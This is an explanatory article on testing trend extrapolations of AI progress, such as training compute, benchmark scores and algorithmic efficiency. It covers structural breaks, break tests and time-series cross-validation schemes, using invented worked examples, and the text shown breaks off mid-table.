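# Testing trend extrapolations of AI progress when the regime may change

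## Trend lines in AI progress and the difference between fitting and forecasting

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past values of a quantity and extends it into the future. The method is common in work on artificial intelligence because several measures of AI progress have risen quickly and fairly steadily for years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computation used to train frontier language models (the most advanced ones at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also says that its main trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

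It is easier to see how closely a trend model's curve fits existing data than to know how well it will predict future data. The best evidence of predictive accuracy would be a long record of past forecasts whose outcomes are now known, but AI has no such record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The remaining option is the backtest, in which the forecaster fits the curve to data from before a chosen past date and scores it on data from after that date.

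### The three quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Each data point is one model, with its release date and total training FLOP. Some developers publish the total. For other models, Epoch AI estimates it by methods that its *Estimation* describes. Where the sizes of the model and its training data are public, Epoch AI counts operations. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training examples times the number of passes over them. Otherwise, Epoch AI starts from the hardware. For example, the developer of the image model ImageGPT reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations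 a second. Epoch AI assumed that training ran at 30% of that peak, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50%, the top of the usual range, would have given 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with an agreed way to mark the answers. Each data point here is one model's score, usually the percentage it got right. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats that score as a joint product of the model, the version of the benchmark, the prompting method, the computation allowed for answering and the judge who marks the result. A change in any of the last four can change the score even when the model stays the same.

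Single benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the leading models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum; Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. METR, another research organisation, instead scores models by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

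Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need, as methods improve, to reach the same performance. Each data point takes more work to produce because researchers must first choose a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the right label had to be among the model's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs until each reached that accuracy and counted the FLOP used. The trend included only designs that needed less compute than every earlier one. There were six in seven years, including AlexNet, and the last needed 44 times less compute than the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures efficiency at fixed performance, and adds the reverse measurement of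 how much capability a fixed amount of compute yields from year to year.

### The straight line through the logarithms

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a steepening curve on ordinary graph paper and a straight line once one takes its logarithm. The standard trend model is therefore

y = a + bt

where y is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity, t is time in years, a is the level at t = 0 and b is the slope. Since one unit of y is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Two other ways of expressing the same slope are common:

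- growth factor per year: g = 10ᵇ
- doubling time in years: log₁₀(2) / b, or about 0.301 / b

A quantity that grows 4x a year has a slope of log₁₀(4) = 0.602 orders of magnitude a year, so it doubles every 0.301 / 0.602 = 0.5 years, or six months. By the same formulas, the fivefold annual growth on Epoch AI's dashboard is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

Rounding a doubling time slightly can make a large difference over a long period. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4x a year since 2010 and calls it a doubling roughly every six months. The exact figure is 5.6 months. Doubling every six months is growth of 4x a year, which multiplies a quantity by about a million over ten years, while 4.4x a year multiplies it by 2.7 million.

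Capability indices don't need a log transform, so forecasters fit the line to the index itself and state the slope in points per year. The index still behaves somewhat like a logarithmic scale. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Fitting and forecasting

The forecaster fits the line by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. The remaining gaps are the in-sample error. To make a forecast, they choose a forecast origin, the date after which no data may be used in the fit, and extend the line to a later date. The time between the two dates is the horizon. The out-of-sample error is the gap between the extended line and the actual value on the later date.

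The usual summary of either kind of error is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For n actual values y and the curve's values ŷ at the same dates,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

RMSE squares the errors, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. When y is a base-10 logarithm, RMSE is in orders of magnitude, so an RMSE of 0.3 means a typical miss by a factor of two and an RMSE of 1 means a factor of ten.

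An invented series shows how much a curve's fitting error and forecast error can differ. Its values, in base-10 logarithms, are 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.1 for years 0 to 5, then 3.5 and 4.3 for years 6 and 7. They follow a line that starts at 0 and rises by 0.6 a year (about 4x growth), with each value shifted by at most 0.1 up or down. The forecast origin is year 5, so the table compares four curves fitted to the first six values and scored on the last two.

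| Curve | Parameters | In-sample RMSE | Forecast for year 6 (actual 3.5) | Forecast for year 7 (actual 4.3) | Out-of-sample RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.086 | 3.67 | 4.28 | 0.12 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.060 | 3.90 | 4.71 | 0.41 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.051 | 3.67 | 4.08 | 0.19 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 0 | 0.0 | −15.3 | 14.1 |

In-sample error must fall or stay level as parameters are added, and here it falls all the way down the table. A straight line is a parabola with its squared term set to zero, so the best parabola can never fit worse than the best line, and in practice it nearly always fits better. The same holds for every further parameter until there are as many parameters as points and the curve passes through all of them. This guarantee doesn't extend outside the sample. The curve that passes through every point misses by 14 orders of magnitude because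 it fits nudges that carried no information about year 6. The cubic beats the parabola by luck, and two held-out points are too few to show which forecasts better.

Even the straight line's fit makes it look slightly more accurate than it is. The rule that produced the numbers misses the first six values by 0.091, which is more than the fitted line does, and the last two by 0.10, which is less. The line is closer on the first six because least squares adjusted it to the nudges in those values. This is why the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* rejects in-sample gaps as a guide to the size of true forecast errors and accepts only performance on data not used in the fit. It is also a reason to start with simple methods, which Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, as less prone to overfitting. The fifth-degree curve is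 an extreme case of overfitting.

The extra parameters in models of AI progress come from adding a bend to the trend line, which requires a date and a second slope, or a jump, which requires one more parameter. These automatically improve the fit to past data, as the extra terms in a fifth-degree polynomial would, though nobody fits such polynomials to AI progress.

### What makes AI data awkward

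Forecasters developed their methods on series such as monthly sales, with hundreds of evenly spaced and fairly exact observations. Data series on AI progress differ in nearly every respect.

The data series behind AI trend lines are short. Epoch AI's database holds over 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling* page, but most are far from the frontier, and fewer still can be used for a question that needs two measurements of the same model. Costa assembled 62 systems for an audit of the public record and found training compute for 43, a METR time horizon for 26, and both for seven. The paper is a preprint and the sample was hand-picked, so the proportions describe only that sample, though it was chosen for this kind of analysis. The data points are also not independent. Successive models from one company share methods and budgets, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came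 from METR's programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52.

The data points are also unevenly spaced in time, because companies choose when to release models. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini Ultra nine months later. Holding out the last five models may therefore remove three years of data or only a few weeks.

The slope of a trend also depends on which models are counted, and most trends count only record-setters or something close to them. For the period from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1x a year among "notable" models and 5.3x a year among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at their release. Compounded over a decade, that difference is a factor of 13. Selecting notable models can also introduce hindsight. A model can qualify as notable if its paper gathers more than 1,000 citations, which takes time, so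 a backtest on notable models can use a sample that nobody could have assembled at the forecast origin.

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. If the best score goes from 40% to 70% in a year, a straight line puts it at 100% a year later and at 130% the year after. A line through the logarithms of the scores also runs past 100%. Forecasters instead use an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards both ends. Scores near either end provide little information because models of quite different ability all score close to 0% or close to 100%. Most benchmarks are also short-lived, so forecasters have few informative points to fit and even fewer to hold out for testing.

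Finally, many of the values are estimates. Epoch AI labels its compute figures "confident", with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely", with a factor of 10, or "speculative", with a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, one of the most important points on the chart, is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. On a trend of 4x a year, a factor of 31 equals two and a half years of growth. Errors of this size largely cancel across many points if they are independent, but not if every estimate relies on the same assumption, such as how fully the chips were used.

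Missing values are a worse problem because they follow a pattern. Costa found no public compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose developers don't release the trained model), including all the closed systems from 2026. All 35 systems that anyone can download had one. A compute trend through the newest public figures may therefore leave out the models at the frontier.

Efficiency and index values can change even when the models stay the same. AlexNet's makers trained it for 90 passes over the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that their factor of 44 would have been 30 if training had stopped at that point. Epoch AI refits its whole index as new results come in, and old models' scores change slightly each time. A careful backtest would need the figures as they stood at the forecast origin (the data vintage), not today's corrected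 ones.

### What a test on past data takes for granted

Better data would ease most of these difficulties, but a good fit to past data would still not rule out a later change in growth. In the invented series, the straight line passed its test, with a typical miss of about 30% on two years it had not been fitted to. Suppose that growth halves after year 7, from 0.6 to 0.3 a year. The line is then too high by a factor of 4 by year 9, and by a factor of about 36 by year 12. The forecaster's eight values, and the result of the test on them, would be the same whether or not growth was about to halve.

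Armstrong (2001) argued in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that forecasters should ideally test a method in the situations where they will use it. Forecasts of AI progress cover the next several years, but a backtest can only use past data. Past data is a sound substitute if the process driving the trend stays the same, but that process depends on companies' budgets, chip supply and training methods, any of which can change. How much should a forecaster rely on a good score on held-out data if they suspect that the process has already changed, or will change before the forecast comes due?

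## What counts as a regime change

A regime is a period in which the same process, with the same parameters, produces the data. A structural break is the date on which one regime gives way to the next. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe a series with m breaks as m + 1 regimes. For a straight-line trend, each regime j has its own level and slope:

y = aⱼ + bⱼt + u

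where u is noise that averages zero. The forecaster sees only the values and their dates, and has to work out how many breaks there are, when they occurred and what changed. Five kinds matter for AI trends.

| Kind of break | What changes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | The level a jumps and the slope b stays the same | A new training method halves the compute needed, once, and efficiency then improves at its old rate |
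| Change of slope | The slope b | The slowdown in training compute that some analysts date to 2018 |
| Change of form | A different curve replaces the straight line | Training compute grows exponentially until electricity supply limits it, then flattens |
| Change in what is measured | The definition of y | A benchmark's maintainers correct faulty questions, and every model's score rises |
| Change in which systems enter the sample | The rule that selects the data points | Developers of the largest models stop publishing their training compute |

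A break can combine several of these. The software company Estima calls a change of slope without a jump a "join" and a change of both slope and level a "full break". The last two kinds in the table can occur while AI progress itself continues as before. A forecast of the published series will still miss, and anyone who reads the bend as a change in AI progress will be wrong.

The size of the noise can change too. Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks* that this changes the range of error around the forecast, but not necessarily the forecast itself.

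### Noise, drift and curves that were never right

A single value far from the trend is probably noise if later values return to the line, whereas after a break they stay away from it. This check works less well when shocks are permanent, for example when a company trains one unusually large model and then bases the size of all its later models on it. The series can then wander far from any fixed line even though the underlying process hasn't changed. Kejriwal and Perron (2009) developed a method for counting the breaks in a trend that works whether shocks are temporary or permanent.

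In gradual drift, the slope keeps changing slightly, so there is no break date to find. A sudden change can look much the same in the data. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, note that shifts usually take time to work through a system, so the data tend to change smoothly instead of in a step. If AI companies all doubled their budgets on one day, training compute would still rise gradually as they bought chips and built data centres.

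A forecast can also fail because the curve was wrong from the start. Suppose a benchmark score follows a single S-curve and reaches 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9% in years 0 to 3. A straight line through the logarithms of these scores fits them to within about 2%. Extending the line gives 83% for year 5 and 217% for year 6, but the S-curve reaches only 50% and 73%. No break occurred, because one curve with fixed parameters produced every score. The form would have changed only if the straight line had been right until something new, such as a shortage of electricity, began to limit growth.

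### Why shifts in level and growth do the most damage

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry worked out which errors make forecasts fail systematically. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, lists the sources of forecast error: parameters that change after the forecast origin, a model that was already wrong, errors in estimating its parameters, an inaccurate starting value, and later random shocks. In his analysis, only a wrong or shifted mean pushes forecasts in one direction on average. The other sources make the errors larger, but the forecasts are still too high about as often as too low.

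A single variable is enough to show why. Suppose that y fluctuates around a mean μ, and that a share ρ of each year's deviation from the mean carries over to the next year:

yₜ = μ + ρ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + u

Just after the forecast origin, year 0, the parameters change to μ* and ρ*. A forecaster who uses the old ones will miss the value for year 1 by

(1 − ρ*)(μ* − μ) + (ρ* − ρ)(y₀ − μ) + u

The middle term comes from the change in ρ, and its size depends on how far y was from its mean in year 0. Since y is above its mean about as often as below it, this term averages zero, and it shrinks toward zero at long horizons. The first term comes from the change in the mean. It does not average out, and it grows with the horizon until the forecast is wrong by the whole shift.

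AI trends keep rising, so they have no fixed mean, but their yearly changes have one, the slope b. If b shifts, every forecast of a yearly change is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and these errors add up in the forecast of the level. If the level jumps once, the forecast is wrong by the size of the jump at every later date. Castle and colleagues show that these errors persist until the forecaster changes the estimate, even if the model was exactly right for all the data before the break.

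They also argue that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure unless something shifts. For instance, leaving out a relevant variable also increases the in-sample error, so the forecaster already expects large misses. They make an exception for models whose constant or trend terms are wrong. An AI trend line has only those terms, so the exception covers cases like the S-curve above.

Petropoulos and colleagues add a mismeasured starting value as a second main cause of systematic failure. This matters less for a line fitted to many models than for AI forecasts that start from the latest frontier model, whose training compute may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Hendry ranks parameter estimation errors low among the causes of failure because they shrink as the sample grows, but this reason is weaker for AI series with only a few dozen points.

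### Testing past data for a break

The standard tests compare the fit of one line with the fit of two. The simplest is the Chow test, available for example through Stata's *estat sbknown* command, which needs a break date chosen in advance:

1. Fit one line to all n points and add up the squared gaps. Call the total S₁.
2. Fit separate lines before and after the chosen date and add up their squared gaps. Call the total S₂.
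3. Calculate F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, and the 4 is the number of parameters in the two lines together.
4. Conclude that the trend changed if F is above a critical value, usually the one that a series without a break would exceed only 5% of the time.

The invented series in the previous section has eight values and no break. Splitting it between years 3 and 4 still reduces the sum of squared gaps by more than a third, from 0.067 to 0.043. But F is only 1.1, and with eight points it would have to exceed 6.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The fit improves no more than one would expect from adding two parameters.

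That critical value is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who picks the date where the chart seems to bend has already searched for the largest F. The econometrician Donald Andrews's test accounts for this search by calculating F at every date in the middle part of the series and comparing the largest with a higher critical value. For two parameters and a large sample, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a 5% critical value for 2F of 5.97 when the date is fixed at the midpoint and 11.72 when the search covers the middle 70% of the series.

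The threshold for declaring a break is higher when many dates are searched, because noise can look like a break at any of them. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual risk is smaller, but still large. According to Andrews's figures, the largest statistic exceeds 10 in a tenth of series with no break.

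These critical values assume explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. In a trend line, the explanatory variable is time, which keeps rising, so the test needs different critical values. Casini and Perron review tests designed for that case. Small samples also cause false alarms. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and found a break that seemed significant at the 1% level (p = 0.008). When he simulated how the statistic behaves in a sample like his, p rose to 0.106, which is not significant at the 10% level. He had about 200 observations, far more than are available for most AI trends.

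The search also leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the two lines would be fitted to too few points. Hansen notes that the tests therefore have little power to detect a break near the end of the sample, which is the part that matters most for forecasting.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared gaps. The forecaster can then test one break against none, two against one, and so on. Casini and Perron warn that this sequence can stop too early. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, for instance, one break may fit hardly better than none. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks at once. Estima points out that the method also cannot handle a slope that changes without a jump in the level, a limitation that matters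 for AI trends.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, offers another way to choose the number of breaks. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit:

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + p × ln(n)

where S is the sum of squared gaps and p is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest BIC wins. For the invented series, one line scores −34.1. Two lines split at the best date score −31.4, counting the date as a fifth parameter, so BIC correctly chooses one line. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, Bai and Perron's sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

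Forecasters can also check whether out-of-sample error has risen well above in-sample error, although noisier data can cause this even if the model is still correct (Casini 2018, *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*).

### How long a change stays hidden

Even with the right test, a forecaster needs data from after the break to detect it. Suppose a trend has one value per quarter, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year (from 4x to 8x annual growth). This noise is fairly mild for AI data, since even the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.29 orders of magnitude, if the errors are normally distributed.

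The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical error in estimating it, is

0.2 / √[ Σ (t − t̄)² ]

where t̄ is the average date of the new observations. For four quarters the sum is 0.3125, so the standard error is 0.36, which is more than the change of 0.3 that the forecaster is trying to detect.

The table shows how the forecaster's position improves. It assumes a forecaster who knows the old line, the break date and the size of the noise exactly, and who declares a change when the estimated new slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. The last two columns also assume that the new line starts where the old one ended, which leaves only the slope to estimate.

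| Quarters after the break | Standard error, new level unknown | Chance of detection | Standard error, no jump in level | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 13% | 0.15 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.19 | 35% | 0.08 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 68% | 0.06 | over 99% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 99% | 0.03 | over 99% |

A change in growth rate is almost impossible to detect in the first year if the level may also have jumped. If the forecaster can rule out a jump, the chance of detecting the change after a year is about even. By then the new trend is already twice as high as the old trend line, and after two years it is four times as high.

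Real forecasters do worse than the table shows because they don't know the old trend line exactly and usually have to search for the date of the change. For a single parameter, Andrews's critical value for such a search corresponds to about 2.9 standard errors. As a rough guide, that threshold would cut the chance of detecting the change after eight quarters from 68% to about 30%.

### One curve or two straight lines

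A smooth acceleration is hard to tell from a break between two straight regimes. Suppose the slope of a trend rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year over four years. Two straight lines that meet after two years, with slopes of 0.675 and 0.825, follow this curve with an RMSE of only 0.011 orders of magnitude, or less than 3%. With noise of 0.2 orders of magnitude, a forecaster would need roughly 1,300 data points from those four years for the difference to reach two standard errors, and quarterly data would provide only 16. A parabola can also closely follow a trend that does break. If the slope jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 halfway through, the parabola's RMSE is 0.022, or about 5%.

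The two descriptions of the steady acceleration lead to very different forecasts. Four years after the data end, the parabola is about eight times higher than the second straight line because its growth keeps accelerating. BIC would probably favour the parabola because it has three parameters and the joined lines have four, including the date of the break. But that reflects the penalty for complexity and is hardly evidence about the process.

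A claim that the regime changed needs support from outside the data series, such as a known change in how developers build or pay for AI models. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is one candidate. This support is much weaker if the analyst first noticed a bend in the trend and then looked for a cause, because AI companies release important models so often that one will be close to almost any date.

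Adding a past break to a trend model can make a forecaster overconfident, even if the break was real, because the in-sample error no longer includes the misses around it. Hendry warned that modelling rare events after they happen lets a model explain the past better than it can forecast the future. If another break is possible, error ranges based on the remaining in-sample error will be too narrow because they don't allow for one.

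## Ways of holding out data from a time series

In-sample error understates how far a forecast will miss, so forecasters hold back part of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and measure the error on the held-back part. They can choose that part in several ways, and after a structural break the choice can change the measured error severalfold.

This example uses an invented series with one value a year, in orders of magnitude. The values rise by 0.5 a year from 0 in year 0 to 4 in year 8, then by 1 a year to 7 in year 11. The series has no noise, so a straight line misses only because the slope changed.

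| Scheme | Years held out | Years used for the fit | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (in-sample error) | None | All 12 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | Each year in turn | The other 11 | 0.42 |
| h-block, with a gap of one year | Each year in turn | All others except its immediate neighbours | 0.62 |
| Blocked | 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–11 in turn | The other nine | 0.71 |
| hv-block, with a gap of one year | The same four blocks in turn | All others except those next to the block | 0.81 |
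| Single final holdout | 9–11 | 0–8 | 1.08 |
| Sequential, one-year horizon, expanding window | 5, 6, … 11 in turn | All earlier years | 0.51 |
| Sequential, one-year horizon, rolling window | 5, 6, … 11 in turn | The previous five years | 0.34 |
| Sequential, three-year horizon, either window | 7, 8, … 11 in turn | Years up to three years earlier | 0.84 |
| Fitting and testing inside each block | The last year of each three-year block | The first two years of the same block | 0 |

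An RMSE of 0.42 is a typical miss by a factor of 2.6, and an RMSE of 1.08 is a factor of 12.

### Random folds

The standard method in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation:

1. Shuffle the observations and divide them into k groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Fit the curve to all the folds except one, and calculate its errors on that fold.
3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
4. Combine all the errors into one RMSE.

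Five or ten folds are common. With as many folds as observations, the method becomes leave-one-out cross-validation, which gives the same result every time because shuffling no longer changes the folds.

Leave-one-out measures how well a curve fills a gap in a series when the values on both sides are available. In forecasting, that is leakage, because the fit uses information that nobody had at the time. When the forecaster holds out year 9 of the invented series, the line is still fitted to years 10 and 11, which already reflect the faster growth. It misses year 9 by only 0.13, whereas a forecast made in year 8 would have missed it by 0.5. Year 11 is the only value that leave-one-out truly forecasts, and the error there is 0.98.

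Neighbouring observations can leak information too. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted an icebreaker's fuel consumption from about 3.9 million records taken at one-second intervals. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test data. Two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split, but −0.36 and −0.10 when the researchers split the same records by date. Almost every record in the random test set had a near-copy from a moment earlier or later in the training data, so the random split barely tested prediction. The simpler linear models did better on the split by date than on the random one.

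Although AI series contain near-copies, such as several versions of one model, random folds can still be useful for choosing a curve to describe the past. Epoch AI has applied them to training compute.

### Blocks and gaps

Blocked cross-validation follows the same steps without the shuffle, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of time. Most held-out values then have no close neighbours in the data used to fit the curve. But unless the held-out block is the last one, the forecaster still fits the curve to data from after it.

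The four blocks of the invented series have RMSEs of 0.68, 0.16, 0.58 and 1.08. The line extrapolates backwards from later data for the first block, fills a gap for the second and third, and forecasts only the fourth. The combined RMSE of 0.71 therefore mixes three different tasks, and it is a better measure of whether one line fits the whole period than of how well the line predicts later values.

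Noise can also carry over from one observation to the next, in which case the values just outside a block contain information about those inside it. The statisticians Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed leaving a gap. Their h-block method holds out one observation and also drops the h observations on each side of it from the fit. Jeffrey Racine's hv-block method does the same around a held-out block. The gap should be long enough for the correlation to fade. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) set the gap to the number of past values that their forecasting model used.

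A gap makes the test harder, but it doesn't stop later data from leaking into the fit. When the forecaster holds out years 6 to 8 and drops years 5 and 9, the line is still fitted to years 10 and 11. A gap also leaves less data to fit. Dropping just one year on each side reduces the fits in the invented series from nine values to seven or eight, and a gap of several years would leave too few points in an AI series that has only 20.

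The word "blocked" has a second meaning. In blocked time-series cross-validation, a term that Chittamuru and colleagues also use, the forecaster usually divides the series into separate blocks, then fits a trend to the early part of each block and tests it on the later part. This keeps later data out of the fit, but the test can't detect a break that falls between two blocks. In the invented series, each three-year block lies entirely before or after the change of slope, so the line passes with an RMSE of zero. This shows only that growth was steady within each block. Anyone reporting a "blocked" test needs to state which method they used.

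### Holding out the end of the series

With a single final holdout, the forecaster picks one date as the forecast origin, fits the curve to the data before it and scores the curve on the data after it. The score measures how well a forecast made on that date would have done. In the invented series, a forecast made in year 8 misses the next three years by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which gives the RMSE of 1.08.

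This scheme is weak because its result depends on one cutoff date. If the forecaster had stopped fitting the line at year 5 and scored it on years 6 to 8, the RMSE would have been zero. A holdout can also lose its independence through repeated use. If the forecaster tries ten curves on the last three years and keeps the best, its error on those years is no longer a fair estimate of its error on new data, because they were used to choose it.

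Sequential holdout uses many origins:

1. Choose a horizon and the smallest amount of data that is enough for a fit.
2. Fit the curve to data up to the first origin and forecast the value one horizon later.
3. Record the error, move the origin forward and repeat until the data run out.
4. Combine the errors for that horizon.

Expanding and rolling windows both fit the trend using only data from before the forecast origin, the point from which the forecast is made. An expanding window uses all of that data, while a rolling window uses only a fixed length of the most recent data. Cerqueira and colleagues cite the forecasting researcher Len Tashman's advice to use several test periods, since any one origin may be unusual.

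At a one-year horizon, both windows forecast years 5 to 8 of the invented series perfectly and miss year 9 by 0.5. The expanding window then misses years 10 and 11 by 0.8 and 0.98, because nine years of slow growth still flatten the fitted line. The five-year rolling window misses them by only 0.6 and 0.45, because it drops one old value each year. A shorter window also has disadvantages, which depend on the noise and on how often breaks occur.

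At a three-year horizon the two windows give identical results. The last origin that can be scored is year 8, because its forecast falls due in year 11. All five forecasts were therefore made before the slope changed. With a longer horizon, the newest forecast that can be checked is older. A test of five-year forecasts of AI progress, for example, can't include any made in the past five years.

Sequential tests also have fewer independent results than they appear to. Forecasts from neighbouring origins use nearly the same data, and one break can cause errors in several consecutive forecasts. In the three-year test, the errors of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 all come from the one change in year 8.

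Software examples often assume far more data than AI trends provide. R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation*, for instance, sets the minimum for a fit at 60 observations and suggests moving the origin 12 observations at a time to save computation. With that minimum, many AI series would have no data left to test after the first fit. Moving the origin one observation at a time takes almost no computation on such short series, but the first few fits may be so uncertain that their errors account for most of the RMSE.

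A forecaster in year 11 cannot use any of these schemes to determine which growth rate will hold next. If growth stays at 1 a year, a line fitted to all 12 values will have an RMSE of 1.52 over the following three years, more than any figure in the table. If growth returns to 0.5 a year, the RMSE will be 0.50.

### Comparisons of the schemes

Several studies have compared these schemes by how well each predicts a model's error on later data. *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, by Bergmeir and Benítez, addresses the complaint that reserving the end of a series wastes data. They tested stationary series, whose mean, variance and correlation over time stay constant. Cerqueira and colleagues report that cross-validation estimated the error more accurately in these tests than a single final holdout. Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical problem with ordinary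 random folds but still recommended blocks.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that random folds are valid when the model is purely autoregressive and its errors are uncorrelated. A purely autoregressive model's only inputs are earlier values of the same series, so each observation and the few values before it form a self-contained example. Shuffling these examples does no harm if the model has captured all the dependence between the values. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) notes that many machine-learning methods for time series are purely autoregressive.

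Bergmeir and colleagues also simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three kinds of process. Cross-validation again beat the single holdout, as long as the model suited the data.

A line fitted to AI data usually meets neither condition. Its input is the date, not the previous values, and its errors are correlated whenever growth speeds up or slows down. In the invented series, the fitted line is too low for the first four years, too high for the next six and too low for the last two. The correlation between one year's error and the next is 0.56. A Ljung-Box test checks for correlation between errors at different distances in time. According to *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Quantargo's copy of the documentation for an R function that runs the procedure, a significant result means k-fold errors may be too low and forecasters shouldn't use them.

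Cerqueira and colleagues objected that the earlier comparisons used stationary, mostly artificial series and gave cross-validation several test sets but the holdout only one. They compared 11 schemes on the same three kinds of artificial process and on 62 real series. They used each scheme to estimate a model's forecasting error from the first 70% of each series. Then they refitted the model to that whole 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and ranked the schemes by how close their estimates were to the actual error.

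On the artificial series, cross-validation generally beat the single holdout, as before. On the real series, the best scheme on average was a repeated holdout, with the single holdout close behind. The repeated version picks ten origins at random, fits the model to the stretch before each one and tests it on the stretch after. The result depended on stationarity:

- On the 31 stationary series, ordinary k-fold had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout.
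- On the 31 non-stationary series, ordinary k-fold was among the worst, and the two kinds of holdout were the best.

Cross-validation tended to underestimate the later error, while the schemes that preserve time order tended to overestimate it. Overestimating the error is safer for anyone worried about overconfident forecasts.

AI trends are non-stationary, since their level keeps rising and their growth rate may change. This favours holdouts that keep the data in order, though the evidence is indirect. Cerqueira and colleagues used real series that were half-hourly, hourly or daily, most with thousands of values, and always predicted the next value. They also varied the length of their artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect, but most AI trends have fewer than 100 values and the forecasts reach years ahead. Repeated holdout is also hard to apply to such short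 series. Their version fits to 60% of the series and tests on the next 10%, which is two values for a trend with 20 points.

### Testing on the strongest models

A further difficulty with AI trends is that the systems a forecaster wants to predict are usually better than any in the data. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It examines methods that estimate a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a small sample of the questions, which is cheaper than running every question on every model.

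The simplest method draws questions at random and uses the model's average score on them. More elaborate methods also use other models' results. For example, mRMR++ selects questions that track the overall score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression from the answers to the full score. Another, gp-IRT, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model.

The researchers took seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, gave each method the results of 30 models and let it use 10% of the questions. In the ordinary test, the 30 models and the test models both came from the full range of scores. In the harder tests, the 30 models came from the weakest 50% or 70%, and the test models were the strongest 30%. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

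| Method | Training and test models from the same range | Trained on the weakest 50%, tested on the strongest 30% | Trained on the weakest 70%, tested on the strongest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
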